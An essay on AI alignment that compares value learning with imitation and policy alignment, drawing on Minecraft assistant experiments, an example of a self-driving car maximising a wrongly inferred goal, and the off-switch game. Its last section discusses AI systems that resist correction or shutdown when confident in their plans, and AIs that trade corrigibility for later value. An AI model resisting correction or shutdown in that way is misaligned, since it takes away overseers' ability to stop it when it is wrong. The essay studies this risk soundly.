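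These results favour inference over plain copying. A robot that imitated the instructive path would tour the good areas forever, even though the tour was useful only for teaching. The other policy-level approaches can avoid this, since a teacher wouldn't approve of a robot that kept repeating her demonstration.

### A test in Minecraft

Assistance games were long limited to toy problems with around ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled them up to a version of the building game *Minecraft* with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person sees the blueprint of a house and builds it in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. The assistant can also place and break blocks but never sees the blueprint. Both score a point for each correct change and lose one for each incorrect change.

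The assistant's neural network predicts which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search program adapted from AlphaZero uses these predictions to plan. Separating prediction from planning was important. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method built at most about 7% of the house, even after several adjustments. Most of its early attempts were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing.

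Laidlaw and colleagues trained their value-inferring assistant with a simulated person that partly imitated real people. Programs that only pursued the goal built much faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly. A behaviour-cloned model, trained on 18 recorded sessions with five people, predicted actions well but built too slowly, apparently because its small errors added up. After ten minutes it had completed 41% of a house, compared with 80% for real people. The researchers therefore combined the cloned model with search, which raised this to 75%, and used the combination to train the assistant.

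They compared it with two assistants trained by imitation. One learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions to predict what the person would do next, and acted only when it was confident, much like software that autocompletes code. For the other, they trained this model further to imitate an experienced player who had acted as the assistant in half of the 18 recorded sessions. Each assistant then worked with the simulated person:

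| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Infers the goal | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people also built the same house four times, once alone and once with each of three assistants. The order varied, and they weren't told which assistant was which. For helpfulness, they gave the goal-inferring assistant 3.1 out of 5, the one trained to imitate a human assistant 1.7, and a real human assistant 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with the goal-inferring assistant than alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

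This is good evidence that inferring goals can work better than imitation when both have little human data. It is weaker evidence about imitation in general, because the model had only nine sessions of a human assistant to copy. The human assistant earned the highest rating, so a faithful copy would have beaten the goal-inferring system. The researchers didn't test training on human approval, partly because it is hard to judge a single step, such as moving left, by itself.

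Minecraft also removes the main difficulty of inferring what a person wants. During training, the program has the true blueprint and can score every block correctly, and the assistant has to consider only houses of a certain size as possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that chatbots could learn in a similar way, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the task was done. For most of what people want, that judge would have no correct answer to check against, so its mistakes would become part of the reward.

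Even with a known set of possible preferences, finding the best way to cooperate is hard. A pair of policies specifies what the human does for each preference and how the assistant responds to each human action. With ten preferences and ten actions on each side, there are 10²⁰ such pairs. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee. The human and the assistant earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would have earned, minus a shortfall per round that shrinks towards zero over many rounds. In the basic version, halving this shortfall takes about sixteen times as many rounds.

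They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share, unless a widely believed assumption about computation is false. This is a worst-case limit, and typical tasks may be much easier. A bigger practical problem is that the guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed learning method too. It also assumes that the assistant's actions don't change her preferences.

### Taking a goal to a new city

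The best argument for learning values is that a goal can still guide action in situations a copied policy doesn't cover. Suppose a self-driving car has taken Maya to work 200 times. She starts at nine, and it always gets her there at 8:40. A system that has copied the route has learned to turn left at the bakery and take the second bridge, which is useless when she moves to another city. But if the car has inferred that she likes to arrive early without getting up too soon, it can use a map of the new city to plan a route.

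Goal inference has a smaller advantage if the imitator has learned from many people in many cities. The imitator might then predict that Maya would drive to her new office by the fastest main road and arrive around 8:40. To predict this, it probably has to represent something like her wish to be early, so a good imitator may get much of the benefit of goal inference without being built for it. The advantage is greatest over narrow systems, such as behaviour cloning from one person's records.

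An inferred goal can also be wrong in a way that shows up only in the new city. Maya's old office opened at 8:40, so she couldn't get in any earlier. Suppose the car concludes that every minute she is early is worth two points to her and every minute of lost sleep costs one. This explains all 200 trips, because arriving before the doors opened would have cost her sleep and gained her nothing. In fact, only the first 20 minutes are worth anything to her. Her new office is open all night, and the two versions of her utility function now disagree:

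| Arrival | Minutes early | Inferred utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:40 | 20 | +20 | +20 |
| 8:30 | 30 | +30 | +10 |
| 0:30 | 510 | +510 | −470 |

If the car maximises the inferred function and can leave no earlier than midnight, it wakes Maya then and gets her to work at 12:30 a.m. A system that predicts her choices and is ten minutes off gets her there at 8:30 a.m., and she loses 10 points. More data from the old city would not have helped, since both functions fit every trip she could have made there. A trip to any office that opened earlier would have exposed the mistake.

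### Why small errors can do great harm

The midnight drive shows how a maximiser can turn a minor error into a large one. The car's function is accurate for every arrival time Maya has experienced, but the car searches all options for the highest score, which lies where the function is wrong. A system that only predicts what Maya would do isn't steered toward that error.

Van Roy presents a theorem that makes the danger more precise, using his example of an agent that settles in an intermediate state instead of going on to its goal. The theorem assumes that the learned reward mixes the true reward with a small share of the value people expect to follow later. However small that share is, there are versions of the example in which an agent that maximises the learned reward gets the worst possible result by the true one. This happens when the goal is valuable enough and the agent has to wait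 long enough between visits. The theorem doesn't show how often real tasks are like this.

A single error in predicting choices can be disastrous too, for example if a mimic wrongly predicts that Nora would transfer all her savings abroad. Small errors can also build up over a long task in which her assistant makes thousands of decisions. Approval-directed and policy-aligned agents do search for the highest score, so they share some of the car's problem. But they score an action by the person's verdict on it, and Maya would object to a midnight drive as soon as she heard about it.

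The harm an error does also depends on which items it concerns. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) studies an assistant that offers a person a set of items from which she makes the final choice, with some risk of error. It proves that mistakes about the ranking of items that are worthless to her always help, while mistakes about the items she values most always hurt.

Suppose a diner wants the soup and the other dishes are worth nothing to her, but she is more likely to order the pasta by mistake than the liver. An assistant that ranks the dishes as she does shows her the soup and the pasta. One that wrongly ranks the liver above the pasta shows her the soup and the liver, and she orders the soup more often. But if the assistant underrates the soup, she may never see it. A slightly wrong utility function is therefore less dangerous when the person makes the final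 choice and the errors concern things she doesn't want.

### Is a policy the coarser target?

A commenter on *Policy Alignment* called a policy "a grosser instrument" than the values behind it, and expected policy-level systems to suffer more from Goodhart's law than systems that learn values. The objection has some merit, because a person's policy combines her goals with her beliefs, habits and mistakes, and a machine that observes only the policy can't tell which parts she would want to keep. Maya, for example, may drive past the bakery because it's the fastest way or because she likes the smell.

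Nobody answered the objection directly in the discussion. Demski came closest by pointing out that the AI avoids planning programs the person distrusts, but this doesn't protect her from a program she trusts by mistake.

The answer depends on whether the system searches for high scores, the distinction Ryan Carey drew. A system that only mimics human choices does little to exploit the flaws in its target, even if that target is coarse. An approval-directed agent searches for actions its model of approval scores highly, so the objection applies in full if that model is poor.

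The target in policy alignment is at least as detailed as in value learning. Demski's formula uses the person's probabilities as well as her utilities, so it contains everything a value learner tries to learn, except a division between beliefs and utilities that her preferences don't determine. If she expects a clever plan to fail, her probabilities count against the plan, whereas a value learner would discard that information. But the AI has to estimate her beliefs as well as her utilities, and each additional estimate may contain errors that optimisation can exploit.

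### Using inferred goals as a tool

The two approaches can be combined. Christiano points out in *Learn policies or goals?* that an approval-seeking agent can use inferred goals as a tool and drop them where people would object. A car built this way could use Maya's wish to be early when planning a route through the new city. If the same wish implied leaving at midnight, the car would predict that she would object and keep to a normal hour.

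Such an agent wouldn't need people to rate a huge number of decisions. Christiano thinks a few ratings could confirm that the overseer approves of actions that lead to outcomes she wants. The agent could then work out what she wants mostly from ordinary behaviour, which is plentiful. It might not need any ratings, because giving a rating is itself an action. If the agent has learned that people generally act to get what they want, it can predict that they will rate decisions for the same reason.

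Christiano also explains why approval is useful even if the agent ends up inferring goals anyway. Engineers who design an inference algorithm already have some standard for comparing versions. Approval makes that standard explicit, since a good algorithm helps the AI find actions people approve of. The AI can then use this standard to improve the algorithm, as its designers would. Christiano values this because he doubts that anyone will soon find the right way to infer real people's goals, and he isn't sure that one exists.

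The agent can use this freedom only if it can predict the objection. That is easy for the midnight drive, but Maya may have no opinion about a complicated change to her pension. Christiano proposes letting other AI systems help the overseer judge. Value learners propose going beyond human judgement by separating the rational part of a person's decisions from the errors, then giving the rational part better algorithms and a better model of the world. Christiano finds this appealing but thinks it is not yet clear whether it can work.

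Some of the systems described above combine the two approaches, using human choices to supply information that the inferred values lack. The robot that obeys ten orders before it acts on its own inferences uses its owner's choices to check its model. The Minecraft assistant infers a goal but relies on a model of human behaviour that researchers built partly by imitation.

### Which AI accepts correction?

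An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. An AI that is learning people's values has some reason to allow this while it is uncertain about them. For example, if Nora tells her assistant to stop, it may conclude that its plan was bad for her. According to Milli and colleagues, *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) found that a robot's willingness to obey depends on how uncertain it is about the human's preferences and how rational the human is.

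A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose the assistant assigns probability p to its plan being good for Nora. A good plan is worth 10 to her, a bad one −10, and stopping 0. She always objects to bad plans, but she also objects to a share m of good ones by mistake. When she objects, the plan is good with a weight of p × m and bad with a weight of 1 − p. The assistant expects to do better by stopping only if m is less than (1 − p)/p:

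| Assistant's probability that the plan is good | It stops only if she wrongly objects to fewer than |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% of good plans |
| 0.99 | 1% of good plans |
| 0.999 | 0.1% of good plans |

The more confident the assistant is, the more reliable Nora has to be before it listens to her. Demski makes the general point in *Policy Alignment* that a value learner can always resist people if it is sure that its plan is good and that they are opposing it irrationally. If the assistant resists Nora and is right, she is better off. But a badly mistaken assistant could be just as confident, and she would need the off switch most in that case.

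Rohin Shah accepted in the discussion that an AI optimising the true utility function probably wouldn't be corrigible. He didn't think this mattered in theory, since such an AI would already be doing what people value. He saw corrigibility as an easier target when nobody can be sure that the AI has the right function.

A policy-aligned assistant has a different reason to stop. Even when it is confident in its plan, it can conclude that Nora wants it to obey stop orders as a rule. She knows that a faulty assistant might be equally confident, and she may accept losing some good plans so that she can stop a terrible one. If she favors the rule, the assistant follows it, even when it expects that stopping this time will cost her money.

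However, she may not want that rule in every case. Suppose she knows that she panics when markets fall, and asks the assistant in advance to ignore any order to sell during a crash. If she then tells it to sell during a crash, her order conflicts with her earlier request. A policy-aligned assistant might refuse the order, either rightly or because it has misjudged what she wants. An assistant that mimics her might also resist being stopped, since people often do.

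*Simplifying Corrigibility* describes a disagreement among researchers about whether corrigibility will appear without special effort. One side expects that an AI trained to want roughly what people want will make itself more corrigible, because people want a corrigible AI. The other side replies that such an AI could still sacrifice corrigibility now to gain more value later. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the researcher Max Harms proposes avoiding this trade-off by making deference to human control the AI's only goal. He argues that even a well-meant goal, such as making the world good, can give an AI reasons to resist shutdown.

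Demski's milder suggestion is to give a policy-aligned AI a strong initial bias towards accepting correction. The AI would then need a lot of evidence to conclude that people didn't want to be obeyed in a particular case. An assistant with this bias would be less likely to ignore a genuine order to stop, but more likely to sell Nora's investments during a crash after she had asked it not to.
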